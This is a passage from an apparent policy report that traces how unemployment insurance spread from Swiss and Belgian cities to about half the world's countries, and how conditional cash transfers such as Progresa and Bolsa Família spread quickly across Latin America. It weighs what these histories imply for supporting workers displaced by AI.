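A fairer comparison is how many years each policy took to reach a given number of countries. The next table uses the median adoption year, by which half of the countries that have so far adopted a policy had done so.

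| Policy | First adoption | Years from first to median adoption | Approximate number of countries by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory education | 1739 | 186 | 77 |
| Work injury schemes | 1854 | 74 | 80 |
| Health care systems | 1883 | 75 | 80 |
| Paid maternity leave | 1884 | 68 | 77 |
| Workplace childcare | 1902 | 50 | 49 |
| Adult basic education | 1921 | 70 | 65 |
| Child benefits | 1926 | 24 | 45 |
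| Long-term care | 1948 | 47 | 24 |
| Convention against job discrimination | 1959 | 16 | 78 |
| Job protection for LGBTQ+ workers | 1985 | 20 | 33 |

Newer policies did not consistently spread faster than older ones. Child benefits reached about 45 countries within 24 years, whereas long-term care, which began 22 years later, took 47 years to reach about 24 countries. Newer policies also had the advantage of many more independent states that could adopt them.

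The type of policy may matter more than its age. The two fastest policies, the convention and the protection of LGBTQ+ workers, are rules against discrimination that cost governments little, while long-term care requires money and staff. Unemployment insurance is also difficult, since Obinger and Schmitt describe it as politically contested and technically complex. However, ten policies are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of age, and they were not chosen at random.

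Adoption dates also overstate how quickly people gained protection. Many early work injury laws only made employers liable, so an injured worker had to prove in court that the employer was at fault. Keonhi Son, who studied paid maternity leave in 160 countries from 1883 to 2018, found that poorer countries widely adopted the ILO's standards but left out informal workers. Spending can also be low. In 2020, nearly 3 billion people lived in countries that spent 3% or less of national income on public social policy, according to Mossig and Obinger.

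## Unemployment insurance, from European cities to half the world's countries

Unemployment insurance is the existing program closest to what workers displaced by AI would need, and it spread very slowly. *Unemployment insurance in the Global South since 1950* (Obinger and Schmitt 2021) lists the years in which 81 countries adopted it. The eighth country (10%) did so in 1919 and the 73rd (90%) in 2010, so the 10-to-90 time is 91 years, compared with an estimated 63 for work injury schemes. Five of the late adopters, including Croatia and Slovakia, had belonged to states that already had insurance, but leaving them out hardly changes the result.

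The pace was uneven. Many countries adopted insurance in bursts after wars, depressions or changes of regime, with long gaps in between.

### Bern and St. Gall

Some nineteenth-century trade unions paid unemployed members from a common fund. But most workers did not belong to a union, and members' contributions alone could not finance adequate benefits.

The Swiss city of Bern opened a public fund in 1893. Membership was voluntary and the fund paid only for winter unemployment, so it attracted mainly building workers and unskilled laborers. At times half the members were out of work in the off-season, and by 1900 the city was paying 75% of the costs.

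St. Gall, also in Switzerland, tried compulsory insurance. A cantonal law of 1894 let towns require lower-paid workers to insure themselves, and the town of St. Gall opened a fund the next year. According to *Social Security In America*, a 1937 volume by the Committee on Economic Security, the US government body that designed the American system, workers with steady jobs moved to neighboring towns to avoid joining. That left the fund with the workers most likely to need it. It ran up a deficit and closed in 1897.

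### Why critics called unemployment uninsurable

The Swiss troubles seemed to confirm a common belief that unemployment could not be insured. One objection was moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care to avoid a loss. In 1904 the director of a Swiss life insurance company argued that workers or employers deliberately caused most unemployment, whereas accidents happened at random.

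Another objection was adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to join. Suppose a fund pays 100 francs to each member who loses a job. It has 50 builders, each with a 30% chance of losing their job, and 50 clerks, each with a 2% chance. The fund can expect to pay out 1,600 francs, so it must charge each member 16. A clerk pays 16 francs for insurance worth 2, and so has good reason to leave. Once the clerks leave, the fund must charge each builder 30 francs.

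Compulsory membership solves this problem if workers cannot avoid it, which requires a scheme larger than one town. But skilled workers who rarely lost their jobs often objected to paying for workers who lost theirs more often.

Recessions also made unemployment difficult to insure, because they put many people out of work at once and nobody could predict when the next one would come. A fire insurer, by contrast, can usually count on most houses not burning down in the same year.

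Opponents had political reasons too. Employers feared that benefits would set a floor under wages and ease the burden on unions' strike funds. Farmers saw unemployment as a city problem and refused to pay for it. Many people believed that the unemployed were lazy or drank too much, and most economists of the time thought that anyone could find work by accepting a lower wage. Accident insurance and pensions faced less of this hostility because they did not pay people who were able to work.

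### The Ghent system

The Belgian city of Ghent avoided most of these objections in 1900 (some accounts say 1901) by leaving insurance to the unions and adding a fixed amount to whatever an unemployed member received from the union fund. Dijon and Limoges in France had already subsidized union funds in 1896 and 1897, but Ghent's version became the model. Milan adopted it in 1905, Strasbourg in 1907, and Mainz, Erlangen and Brescia in 1909. The American insurance expert Isaac Rubinow called it the "first successful method of organizing social unemployment insurance".

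The Ghent system met less resistance because it required little of the groups that opposed insurance. Employers paid no contributions, and farmers did not have to pay for the city subsidies. Unions kept control of their funds and had something new to offer members. The system was cheaper for governments to run than a public scheme, and it probably reduced moral hazard, since union officials knew the trade and were mostly spending their members' own money. In Belgium just before the First World War, members' contributions paid for almost 60% of benefits, cities for a little over 25%, and the provinces and the national government for the rest.

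The Ghent system covered too few workers. Around 1914, only about 130,000 Belgian workers had insurance through unions or similar bodies. Workers outside the unions generally had none, and the subsidies did not build up reserves for a depression. Voluntary insurance survives in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and proposals for dealing with AI job loss have also included union-run insurance.

### The first national laws

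The first national laws subsidized voluntary funds, as Ghent had. France passed one in 1905, Norway in 1906 and Denmark in 1907, although some accounts put the Norwegian and Danish laws a year later. The 1915 date that the Committee on Economic Security gives for Norway's law belongs to a later law, according to a table by the US Social Security Administration. Few workers belonged to these funds at first. Norway's had 9,000 members in 1907, Denmark's 105,000 in 1910 and France's about 50,000 in 1913.

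Britain introduced the first national compulsory scheme in 1911. The network of public employment exchanges it had opened two years earlier could check whether a claimant was really looking for work. Workers, employers and the state all contributed. The scheme covered about 2.25 million people, roughly a tenth of the labor force, in trades such as building, shipbuilding and engineering where unemployment was common. Restricting it to trades with similar risks limited the adverse selection seen in Bern, and because it was compulsory nationwide, workers in these trades could not avoid it by moving to another town, as they could in St. Gall.

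The critics were right in one respect, however. The planners assumed that unemployment in the insured trades would average 8.6% over a business cycle. The actual rate was lower for nine years, and the fund built up reserves. In November 1920 the government extended insurance to about 11 million more workers and lowered the assumption to 5.32% because their jobs were safer. A depression began within a month, the reserves were gone by the middle of 1921, and unemployment then stayed near or above 10% for more than a decade. The fund borrowed from the treasury to keep paying benefits.

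### Three waves up to 1950

Most countries that adopted unemployment insurance before 1950 did so during or after one of three emergencies. The table uses Obinger and Schmitt's dates.

| Years | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–1911, before the First World War | France, Norway, Denmark, United Kingdom | 4 |
| 1916–1927, First World War and aftermath | Netherlands, Finland, Soviet Union, Spain, Italy, Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Luxembourg, Ireland, Poland, Switzerland, Bulgaria, Germany | 14 |
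| 1934–1938, Great Depression | Sweden, United States, Yugoslavia, South Africa, New Zealand | 5 |
| 1940–1947, Second World War and aftermath | Canada, Australia, Greece, Japan | 4 |

The total is 27, but some counts give 26, perhaps because they leave out the Soviet Union, whose scheme existed mostly on paper and ended in 1930. Dates also vary with what a historian counts as adoption. Canada's parliament passed a national insurance law in 1935, but it was unconstitutional. Parliament passed a valid one in 1940, after a constitutional amendment.

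Obinger and Schmitt (2020), in *How war helped facilitate the introduction of unemployment insurance in the West*, tested whether the countries that suffered most from war were more likely to adopt unemployment insurance. They built an index from a war's length, its deaths as a share of the population, and whether a country had been a battlefield or occupied. In the two years after a war, the predicted likelihood of adoption was 2.3% for a country that had not fought and almost 20% for one hit very hard. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand sent troops overseas in the First World War but had no fighting at home, and none adopted national unemployment insurance in the 1920s.

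The First World War helped spread unemployment insurance for several reasons. Armies sent home millions of soldiers just as munitions factories were closing, and politicians feared revolution. The taxes, labor ministries and employment exchanges that governments had gained during the war later made it easier to collect contributions and check claims. Lost trade also put people out of work in the Netherlands and Switzerland, which had stayed neutral.

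A common shock could explain so many laws within a decade, even if no government had looked abroad. The evidence of foreign influence is in the content of the laws. Ireland kept the British scheme after independence, and South Africa modeled its 1937 law on Britain's, though it excluded Black African workers. The newly founded ILO recommended unemployment insurance at its first conference in 1919 and later sent experts to help governments with their plans. In Japan, the American occupation authorities imposed insurance in 1947. The timing of the laws seems to have depended largely on emergencies, but foreign examples helped shape their content.

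Emergencies did not always produce permanent insurance quickly. Germany began paying emergency unemployment relief in November 1918, the month of the armistice, and planned to stop after a year. It required employers and workers to contribute from 1923 and passed an unemployment insurance law only in July 1927. Germany had pioneered social insurance, but it adopted unemployment insurance 16 years after Britain.

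By 1935, compulsory laws covered about 43.7 million workers, according to the Committee on Economic Security, and voluntary schemes covered 4.2 million. Britain and Germany accounted for 27.5 million. The compulsory total overstates protection because it includes 1.8 million Canadians under the law that failed and nearly 7 million Americans, most of whom could not yet claim benefits.

### Why some governments cut benefits in the Depression

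The Depression led governments without insurance to adopt it, but several that already had it made it less generous. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that every unemployed person receives a share r of an average wage, that u is the unemployment rate, and that contributions from current wages must cover all the benefits. The contribution rate then has to be

c = r × u / (1 − u)

If benefits replace half of wages, 5% unemployment requires a contribution of 2.6% of wages. At 20% unemployment the required rate is 12.5%, almost five times as high, because there are four times as many people to support and fewer people paying. A government with too little in reserve must borrow, cut benefits, or raise contributions when firms are already struggling.

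Germany tried all three. The government lent the fund large sums in 1928 and 1929, and by October 1930 it had raised contributions to 6.5% of wages. On the assumptions above, that rate pays for benefits at an unemployment rate of about 11.5%, but by 1932 German unemployment was far higher. The government reduced benefits and required claimants to prove need after six weeks. In November 1935, only 19% of Germany's 2 million registered unemployed received ordinary insurance benefits. Half received emergency benefits or local relief, and 30% received nothing.

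Britain's coalition government cut benefits by 10% in 1931 and introduced a means test for the long-term unemployed, but it reversed the cut in 1934. In Belgium, nearly all the union funds had gone bankrupt by 1934, and the national government took over their obligations.

Politics also affected the response. Right-wing governments in Germany and Austria chose austerity, while Denmark made benefits more generous and Switzerland increased its subsidies and let some workers claim for longer. A country that already has unemployment insurance when a shock hits does not have to wait for a law, but the benefits may not last. Long-lasting unemployment from AI would put the same pressure on any scheme that depends on payroll contributions.

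### How the United States went from one state to 48

In 1931, legislators in at least 17 American states considered unemployment insurance bills. Only Wisconsin passed one, in January 1932, and no other state followed for the next three years.

Competition gave each state one reason to wait, even if its legislators thought insurance was a good idea. A state that taxed its employers to pay for insurance would raise their costs above those of rivals in other states, and it might lose business.

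The Social Security Act of August 1935 removed that reason. It imposed a federal payroll tax on employers with eight or more workers, and the rate rose from 1% in 1936 to 3% in 1938. Employers could deduct from this tax what they paid into an approved state insurance fund, up to 90% of the tax.

Suppose covered employers in a state pay $100 million in wages and the tax is at its full rate. Without a state insurance law, they owe the federal government $3 million, and the state's unemployed workers get no insurance. If the state passes a law with a 2.7% contribution, the employers still pay $3 million in total, but $2.7 million goes into the state's fund and only $0.3 million to the federal government. Employers in every other state pay the same tax, so adopting insurance no longer puts a state at a disadvantage. A state that refuses gives up $2.7 million in benefits.

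Nine more jurisdictions passed laws during 1935, most of them while Congress was still considering the act. By 1937 every state had a law. An Alabama company argued that the credit coerced the states, but the Supreme Court upheld it in May 1937.

Switzerland's federal government also lacked the power to impose unemployment insurance, so it subsidized insurance funds instead. From 1924 it paid 30% of the benefits of union funds and 40% of those of public and joint funds. It took about ten years for all 25 cantons to pass laws, and only 13 of them made insurance compulsory. The American system was probably faster because it penalized states that waited, while the Swiss one only rewarded cantons that acted and left them to find the rest of the money. But the countries differed in many other ways, and the United States was in a depression at the time.

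Unemployment insurance spread faster among the American states than anywhere else on record, but that depended on a central government that could tax employers in every state. The ILO can recommend a policy, but no world body can impose such a tax on countries that refuse.

Even in the United States, payments came late. The federal act required each state to collect contributions for two years before paying benefits, to build reserves. Wisconsin paid its first benefits in 1936, and most other states started in 1938 or later. Someone who lost a job in 1930 would have waited about eight years. Starting a contributory scheme takes time even when an administrative system already exists. When Britain added farm workers to its scheme in 1936, it collected contributions for six months before paying anyone.

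### Who the American law left out

The American drafters studied foreign schemes closely. The government's Committee on Economic Security told Americans in a 1935 pamphlet, *Social Security At Home And Abroad*, that their country was "at least 25 years behind the times". *Left Out* (2016), a historical study of the act, finds that 23% of the committee's background reports on unemployment compensation were mainly about Europe. Two ILO experts also advised the committee.

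*Left Out* argues that the drafters also copied a gap in coverage. Roosevelt's original bill included farm and domestic workers, but the act excluded them from both unemployment and old-age insurance. These exclusions left out 65% of Black workers and 40% of white workers.

Many scholars attribute the exclusion to race. They argue that southern Democrats, who held powerful positions in Congress, wanted to keep Black workers dependent on white employers. *Left Out* questions this because some southern senators opposed excluding farm workers and more than three quarters of the excluded workers were white. The historian Mary Poole traces the exclusion to the committee's staff, especially its director, Edwin Witte, and other experts from Wisconsin. Committee members said collecting contributions from millions of farms and households would be too difficult.

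The argument that the United States copied the exclusion of farm and domestic workers rests on foreign laws. No compulsory national scheme before 1935 covered these workers when it began. Abraham Epstein, a leading advocate of social insurance, told Congress that no other country had dared to include them at first. Witte had followed the British scheme since the 1920s and knew that it left out farm workers.

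Britain and the United States excluded farm workers for different reasons, which suggests that Americans adopted the rule without its original justification. Early British researchers paid little attention to farm workers because their jobs seemed secure, while American experts thought farm work too unstable to insure. The administrative problem was also less serious than the committee believed. An ILO expert and a British official proposed that employers buy stamps at the post office and stick them in each worker's book, and Britain extended insurance to farm workers only a year later.

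But imitation is hard to separate from shared circumstances here. Every country may have found small employers difficult to tax, and *Left Out* acknowledges that it cannot rule this out. Witte wrote that American labor laws had traditionally exempted farm and domestic work, so he had a precedent at home too. Race could also have mattered, since it helps explain why so many Black workers were in these jobs.

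Whatever the cause of the gap, Congress did not bring these workers into the system until 1976, 41 years after the original act, although Witte had wanted to include them as soon as it was practical. A country that copies a tested program to save time may also copy its exclusions, which can take much longer to correct than the program took to adopt.

### Adoption since 1950

After 1950 the spread almost stopped. Only six countries in Obinger and Schmitt's data adopted unemployment insurance in the next three decades. Eight followed in the 1980s, 18 in the 1990s, 13 in the 2000s and nine between 2010 and 2016. The surge in the 1990s came largely from the collapse of communism. Communist governments had mostly claimed that unemployment did not exist. Their successors needed insurance quickly when state firms began to lay people off, and seven post-communist countries adopted it in 1991 alone.

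Obinger and Schmitt studied what predicted the adoption of unemployment insurance in 104 countries that had none in 1950, nearly all of them outside the West. They followed each country year by year until it adopted a compulsory scheme, and compared the years in which countries adopted one with the years in which they didn't. They also tested three variants of this basic model, adding corruption to one, trade to another and inflation to the third. The table gives odds ratios from the basic model and from the variant with inflation, which covers 98 countries. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

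| Factor | Basic model | Last variant |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 5.9 (1.3 to 27) | 6.0 (0.9 to 41) |
| ILO membership | 202 (12 to 3,500) | 33 (0.1 to 10,000) |
| Adoption within the region, from none to all | 735 (6 to 93,000) | 132 (0.3 to 69,000) |

Countries in armed conflict had about six times the odds of adopting unemployment insurance. ILO members and countries with more adopters in their region were also more likely to adopt it, while countries with many ethnic groups were less likely. Income per person and democracy made no clear difference.

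The regional effect looks enormous because it compares a region where no country has unemployment insurance with one where every country does. In the basic model, the odds of adoption roughly double when the share of adopters in the region rises by ten percentage points.

All these estimates are very uncertain. The effects of ILO membership, regional adoption and ethnic diversity are statistically significant in the first two variants but not in the last, where armed conflict is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. One likely reason for the uncertainty is that few countries stayed outside the ILO for long, which leaves little to compare. The study supports the idea that countries influence their neighbors, but it cannot show how strongly, or whether countries learned from results or merely conformed.

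Economic crises had no significant effect, which seems to contradict the history before 1950, but this is weak evidence that crises do not matter. The estimate for economic growth is even less precise than the others, and Obinger and Schmitt averaged their data over five years, which would blur a short recession. They also mention that Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Thailand and Barbados introduced or expanded insurance after economic or financial crises. More recently, the pandemic led several governments to extend benefits.

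A crisis may also be less likely to lead a country to adopt unemployment insurance if most people there work informally. The insurance requires employers who report wages and officials who can check whether someone is out of work, and a government cannot put these in place in a few months. This could explain why many poorer countries went through severe recessions without adopting it.

### Coverage today

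The ILO's *Building Rights-Based Unemployment Protection Schemes* (2025) counts 93 out of 195 countries with an unemployment protection scheme in law, including tax-funded schemes, while 153 have old-age insurance. Countries usually introduce work injury protection first, then pensions and health benefits, and unemployment protection near the end. The ILO advises countries with many informal workers and weak administration to build the easier programs first and use tax-funded support for the unemployed in the meantime.

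In another 80 countries, the law requires only severance pay from the employer. The amount does not depend on how long a worker stays unemployed, and the ILO notes that employers often pay late or not at all when business is bad. A few countries instead require workers to save in individual accounts. These offer little to young workers, who have had little time to save and whose jobs seem the most exposed to AI so far.

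Nearly half of the world's workers have legal coverage, but only 16.7% of unemployed people receive benefits. The share is 56.1% in high-income countries, 2.5% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.2% in low-income countries. Many unemployed people don't qualify because they worked informally, haven't contributed for long enough or have used up their entitlement. If a fast enough response must reach more than half of displaced workers, high-income countries as a group only just meet that condition today, and the share receiving benefits doesn't measure whether payments are adequate or last long enough.

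## Conditional cash transfers in Latin America

Conditional cash transfers spread through most of Latin America in 12 years, whereas unemployment insurance has taken more than a century to reach about half the world's countries. A conditional cash transfer is a regular payment to a poor family on condition that its children attend school and health checks. The government has to find people who are short of money, decide who qualifies and pay them every month, as it does when it supports displaced workers.

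Brazilian cities had the first programs. *Bolsa Família, Its Design, Its Impacts and Possibilities for the Future* (Soares, 2012) describes three that began independently in 1995, in Campinas, Brasília and Ribeirão Preto. Mexico started Progresa, the first large national program, in August 1997.

### How the programs work

Mexican officials used census data to identify the poorest rural communities, then surveyed every household there to decide which ones qualified. Mothers received the money every two months. A family got a grant for each child in grades 3 to 9 who attended school more than 85% of the time, and a separate payment for food if its members kept their clinic appointments. Teachers and health workers had to confirm attendance and clinic visits before the program paid. Officials considered what a child could earn by working when they set the school grants, and made them slightly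 higher for girls in secondary school, who tended to drop out earlier than boys.

By the end of 1999, Progresa was paying 2.6 million families, about 40% of those in rural Mexico, at a cost of 0.2% of national income. The average payment was about 20% of what a family had previously consumed.

Brazil merged its national programs into Bolsa Família in 2003, with more lenient rules than Mexico's. Borges (2022) contrasts the two designs in *Human Capital versus Basic Income*. Mexico tested families' means strictly and withheld the money as soon as a family broke a condition. Brazil accepted the incomes that families reported, warned them first, and withheld a month's money only after a third violation. It also paid a basic amount to extremely poor households without children. Borges finds that left-wing governments in the region tended to run broader programs, closer to the Brazilian model.

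### The Progresa trial

Mexico could not start Progresa everywhere at once, and it used the delay to test the program. It randomly assigned 506 poor localities in seven states, 320 to start early and 186 to serve as a comparison group until about the end of 1999. Interviewers visited some 24,000 households repeatedly between November 1997 and November 1999, and the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) in Washington analyzed the results.

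The researchers compared changes over time in the two groups:

effect = (program localities after − before) − (comparison localities after − before)

Suppose enrollment rises from 60% to 70% in the program localities and from 60% to 63% in the others. The estimated effect is 7 percentage points, because 3 of the 10 points would probably have occurred without the program. This assumption is credible because the localities that started early were chosen at random.

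The largest effects were on children entering secondary school. *PROGRESA and Its Impacts on the Welfare of Rural Households in Mexico* (Skoufias, 2005) reports that enrollment at that stage rose by more than 20% for girls and about 10% for boys. *Is PROGRESA Working?* (Skoufias and McClafferty, 2001) estimates that children would gain about 0.7 years of schooling on average. Children in the program were ill 12% less often, and there was no sign that adults worked less because of the money.

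IFPRI delivered its reports to the program between November 1998 and November 2000, and Skoufias and McClafferty published their summary in July 2001, nearly four years after the program's launch. Colombia had already enacted its own program in March 2000, and the summary mentions that the model was spreading to Honduras, Nicaragua and Argentina. These governments may have heard about early findings, but they could not have seen the full results when they decided to adopt the model.

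The evaluation probably mattered more for later adopters. Parker and Todd (2017), in *Conditional Cash Transfers*, credit it with much of Progresa's influence as a model for other countries. The evaluation also helped the program survive in Mexico after the opposition won the presidency in 2000. The new government kept Progresa under the name Oportunidades.

Evidence on the long-term effects took far longer. A study by Susan Parker and Tom Vogl, which came 21 years after Progresa's launch, found that childhood exposure to the program had added 1.4 years of schooling, twice the early estimate (summarized in NBER, *Conditional Cash Transfers Boosted Education and Earnings*, 2018). Governments could learn sooner whether a benefit for displaced workers arrives and keeps people out of poverty.

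### Seventeen countries in 12 years

In *Surges vs. Waves*, Vega (2023) compares the spread of conditional cash transfers in Latin America with that of public-private partnerships, in which private companies finance and build public infrastructure and recover the cost later from the state or users.

| | Conditional cash transfers | Public-private partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| First national adoption in the region | Mexico, 1997 | Chile, 1996 |
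| Spread | 17 countries in 12 years | 14 countries in 20 years |
| Adoptions per year | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Who started the process | The president in every country | The president in all but two |
| Enacted without the legislature | All but one | Two |
| Time from enactment to first results | Usually a couple of months to the first payments | Usually more than a year to the first project offered to investors |

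If these 17 countries are taken as the eventual adopters, the 10-to-90 time for cash transfers in the region was at most 12 years. The time for unemployment insurance was 91 years, but that covers the whole world. Latin American countries have similar political systems and mostly share a language, which makes it easier to copy each other's policies.

The number of people covered also grew quickly, from 1.5 million in 1997 to 131.8 million in 2015, or about one in five people in the region, according to Borges. Counts of countries with these programs worldwide are less reliable. Borges gives 40 for 2015, Parker and Todd more than 60 in 2017, and NBER more than 80 in 2018. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the differences, so the counts probably reflect different definitions.

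### Why presidents hurried

Vega argues that presidents rushed cash transfers because they expected the payments to make them popular. The payments reached many people within months, and voters could easily tell whom to thank. A highway built through a partnership takes years, and a later president may open it.

Presidents also had the power to act quickly. All but one enacted the program without first asking the legislature, mostly by decree and sometimes through an agreement with an international organization. Legislators could object later, when they voted on the decree or the budget, but by then blocking the program would have meant taking money away from poor families. Partnership laws usually went through the legislature and took an average of 275 days from bill to enactment, and 27 months in Mexico and Costa Rica.

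Braun and Gilardi's condition for attempting a reform shows how popularity and decrees work together:

n × U(new) − m × U(old) > C / p

In the earlier invented example, the government did nothing because the left side was 1 and the right side was 2. A decree that is certain to take effect raises p, the reform's chance of getting through, from one half to 1. This lowers the right side to 1, which only equals the left side, so the government still does nothing. If expected popularity also raises U(new), the government's gain from the new policy, from 10 to 11, the left side becomes 1.6 (0.6 × 11 − 0.5 × 10). The government would then issue a decree, but it still wouldn't try the legislature, where the right side is 2.

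Decrees annoy legislators and can look undemocratic to voters, so Vega expects presidents to save them for policies with a large and immediate reward.

However, skipping the legislature explains only a small part of the difference in speed. If every partnership law had passed on the day a president proposed it, each would have come about nine months earlier, and the spread would still have taken around 19 years. Most of the gap must come from how soon presidents took an interest. Colombian specialists began discussing partnerships in 2006, but the president had other priorities, and the law passed only in 2012, under his successor.

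Vega's evidence on motives is also thinner than his evidence on procedure. It comes from 48 interviews in two countries, many of them with former officials recalling decisions made 10 or 20 years earlier. Some of these accounts are more credible because the officials were describing their own side's calculations, which were not especially flattering. Researchers disagree on whether the programs won votes, but Vega's argument requires only that presidents thought they would.

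### Colombia and Argentina

In 2000 Colombia was in its deepest economic crisis in 60 years. President Andrés Pastrana had lost more than 10 points of approval in his first year and needed help from the International Monetary Fund, which came with unpopular austerity. Officials close to the cabinet proposed a program like Mexico's, and one cabinet member later called it an "antidote" to the austerity.

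Pastrana's government created Familias en Acción on March 15, 2000, through an executive-branch council whose decisions did not need congressional approval. According to a cabinet member, this also kept legislators from each demanding that the program start in their own town. International organizations had asked for pilot tests first, but the government went ahead without waiting for the results. In 2001 the program paid benefits to more than a million people.

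Argentina moved even faster once it decided to act. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's approval rating had fallen from 50% to 30%, and her side lost the 2009 midterm elections. Her economy minister suggested a cash transfer, and a small group prepared it in secret. Kirchner announced the Universal Child Allowance by decree on October 29, 2009, and said payments would start the following month.

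The announcement surprised the social security officials who had to make the payments. One of them recalled that they had two million children on file without any information about the parents, and had only days to find out the parents' incomes. Parents could check by text message whether their children were registered, but so many did that the system collapsed. The agency also ran short of debit cards. Even so, 3.3 million children received the money in November.

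Argentina was nevertheless the last of the 17 countries to adopt the model, 12 years after Mexico. Kirchner's party had ignored six earlier proposals in Congress, partly because its leaders preferred benefits that local politicians could hand out themselves. So Argentina needed only about a month from announcement to payment, but more than a decade to reach the decision. (Some researchers count a smaller Argentine program from 2005, which would shorten the wait but still leave it at about eight years.)

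It also helped that Argentina already had a social security agency with records on many of the children and a way of paying families. A country without these could have issued the same decree on the same day and paid far fewer people in November.

### Lenders, experts and norms

Other researchers give more weight to influences from abroad. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank promoted the programs and lent money for them. IFPRI reports that in 2001 the Inter-American Development Bank approved what was then its largest loan, to expand Progresa. IFPRI credits its own evaluation for much of that decision. The bank also helped finance Nicaragua's program and made an evaluation part of the loan.

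Vega replies that the World Bank also promoted partnerships, and has had an office for them since 1999, yet they spread half as fast. This is a fair objection to the claim that promotion explains everything, but it assumes that the two policies received similar help. A loan can fund payments to families directly, whereas a partnership still has to attract private investors. Some of the enactments that Vega attributes to presidents acting alone were also agreements with international organizations, so his figures do not fully separate the two explanations.

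Lenders did not always speed up adoption. In Colombia, they wanted pilots first. In Chile, officials were working with the World Bank on a program for 2003 when the president decided to start in 2002.

Networks of experts may also have carried the idea between governments. *How Do Ideas Travel?* studies the role of such a network, which it calls an epistemic community, and of international organizations. Colombia partly fits this account, since officials brought the Mexican model to Pastrana. But Colombian experts on partnerships later spent two years explaining their model to President Álvaro Uribe's government, which was not interested.

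The programs may also have become something respectable governments were expected to have. *The diffusion of Conditional Cash Transfer programs in the Americas* (Sugiyama, 2011) describes them as a new norm in development policy and notes that some countries adopted them without enough schools and clinics to meet the extra demand. A government that had studied why Progresa worked would probably have noticed the shortage, so these cases look more like emulation than learning. They also fit Vega's account, because a president who mainly wants to pay voters can do so without adequate schools and clinics.

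Kurt Weyland argues that officials rely on mental shortcuts. They rarely survey all the options, and instead notice a striking example nearby, read too much into its early success and copy it with few changes. The governments that followed Mexico before the full results were out acted much as he describes. But Chile was also a prominent example for partnerships, so shortcuts do not explain why presidents hurried to adopt cash transfers and not partnerships.

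Ideology does not explain the speed either. *The Politics of the diffusion of Conditional Cash Transfers in Latin America* (Pena, 2014) covers 19 countries and finds no sign that the region's turn to the left drove the expansion. Left-wing presidents enacted more of the partnership laws than right-wing presidents did.

These accounts mostly explain different things. The influence of lenders, experts and neighboring countries helps explain why so many presidents had the same design available, and Vega explains why they adopted it so quickly. But he compares only two policies, and he can't rule out all the other differences between them as explanations. For example, he checks that they were equally complex by counting the government bodies named in each law, which is a crude measure.

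### What haste cost

Many of the programs started with serious flaws. Peru's, created in 2005, paid some of the wrong families and failed to check whether families met the conditions. Argentina had no system to verify that children were attending school or seeing a doctor. A former official there told Vega that a later review found about 40% of recipients should not have qualified. The government changed the rules so they could stay, because removing so many people would have been a political problem.

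Brazil's early programs had similar trouble. Vega cites a 2004 evaluation in which only 19% of schools reported attendance, so families who broke the conditions seldom faced a penalty. His source, *Brazil's Bolsa Escola Program* by de Janvry, Finan and colleagues, draws on a survey of 260 municipalities in four northeastern states, so the figure may not hold for the whole country. By mid-2003 Brazil also had four federal programs, run by different agencies with separate records. Soares points out that one family could receive all four benefits while a neighbor in the same situation received none.

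Governments that copied Progresa often did not check whether recipients met the program's conditions. The Progresa trial measured the effect of money and enforced conditions together, so it could not show what the money would do alone.

Political motives did not always make the programs worse. *Local Electoral Incentives and Decentralized Program Performance* (De Janvry, Finan and Sadoulet, 2012) found that Brazil's school grant reduced dropout by 8 percentage points, and that the effect was 36% larger where the mayor could run for reelection. The earlier survey found that voters rewarded mayors who covered more families and paid fewer people who were not poor. At least in these Brazilian towns, voters seem to have cared how well the program worked, contrary to Vega's assumption that a program's flaws do not hurt its popularity.

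Brazil also fixed much of its monitoring problem without stopping payments. According to Soares, it had no effective monitoring until September 2006. It tracked school attendance for 63% of the children concerned in the second half of that year, and for 85% by 2008. In November 2025 the share was 86% to 93%, depending on the region (Brazilian government, 2026). Health checks were harder to track, and in 2008 Brazil still missed more than a third of families.

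### Which flaws matter for displaced workers

If the aim is simply to pay people, it hardly matters whether anyone checks that they meet the conditions. Soares argues that this is true even of Bolsa Família, which he sees mainly as social protection. He says strict enforcement takes money from the families who most need it, since they often live far from schools and clinics. A laid-off clerk would not have to prove that a child had been vaccinated to be paid, and some governments have tried payments with no conditions at all.

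If 40% of recipients do not qualify for a cash transfer program and everyone gets the same amount, the government spends two thirds more than it needs to. The extra spending may be acceptable for a few months in an emergency, but it is harder to defend if AI keeps people out of work for years. Argentina's experience suggests that governments find it difficult to remove recipients later.

The most serious flaw is missing people who qualify, and lists of poor families are likely to miss the newly unemployed, who may have been earning good salaries when the lists were made. Brazil's registry, for instance, updates a family's details only every two years, and less often if the municipality falls behind. Soares estimates that over two years about twice as many families fall into poverty as are poor in any given month.

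Bolsa Família also had a fixed budget when Soares wrote. Once the money ran out, new families could join only as others left, and in the program's early years about two million eligible families were waiting. In June 2009 the government raised the limit to 12.9 million families, partly because of the world financial crisis. The government had to decide to do this because the program had no trigger to admit people automatically as incomes fell.

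The payments are also too small to live on. Soares's figures imply that Bolsa Família paid an average of about 84 reais a month per family in 2009. The program's poverty line was 140 reais per person, so the average payment was 15% of the 560 reais that a family of four with no other income needed to reach it. These programs could therefore pay people quickly without supporting them adequately.

Larger payments would be harder to introduce by decree. Bolsa Família cost 0.4% of national income in 2009. Replacing half the wages of a tenth of the workforce would cost about 5.6% of the remaining wages, or nearly 3% of national income in a country where wages make up half of it. A president can start a program of that size by decree, but would soon need the legislature to approve the funding.

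A country can reuse its delivery system for cash transfers. Governments that had built registers and payment channels for poor families used them to send extra money during the pandemic.

### Programs that ended

Fast adoption does not guarantee that a program will last. Nicaragua's program reduced stunting among young children by 6 percentage points, according to IFPRI. The government extended it in 2003 after seeing the results, but it closed a few years later.

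In 2019, Mexico ended its own program, by then called Prospera, after more than 20 years. The program had one of the best research records of any social policy in the world, and that evidence had helped keep it in place through a change of government in 2000. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador nonetheless replaced it with school scholarships and dropped the health checks.

Brazil's right-wing government replaced Bolsa Família with a similar benefit called Auxílio Brasil in 2021, and its left-wing successor brought the old name back in 2023. Both governments paid families through the same registry and federal bank.

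## Basic income experiments and the few adoptions that followed

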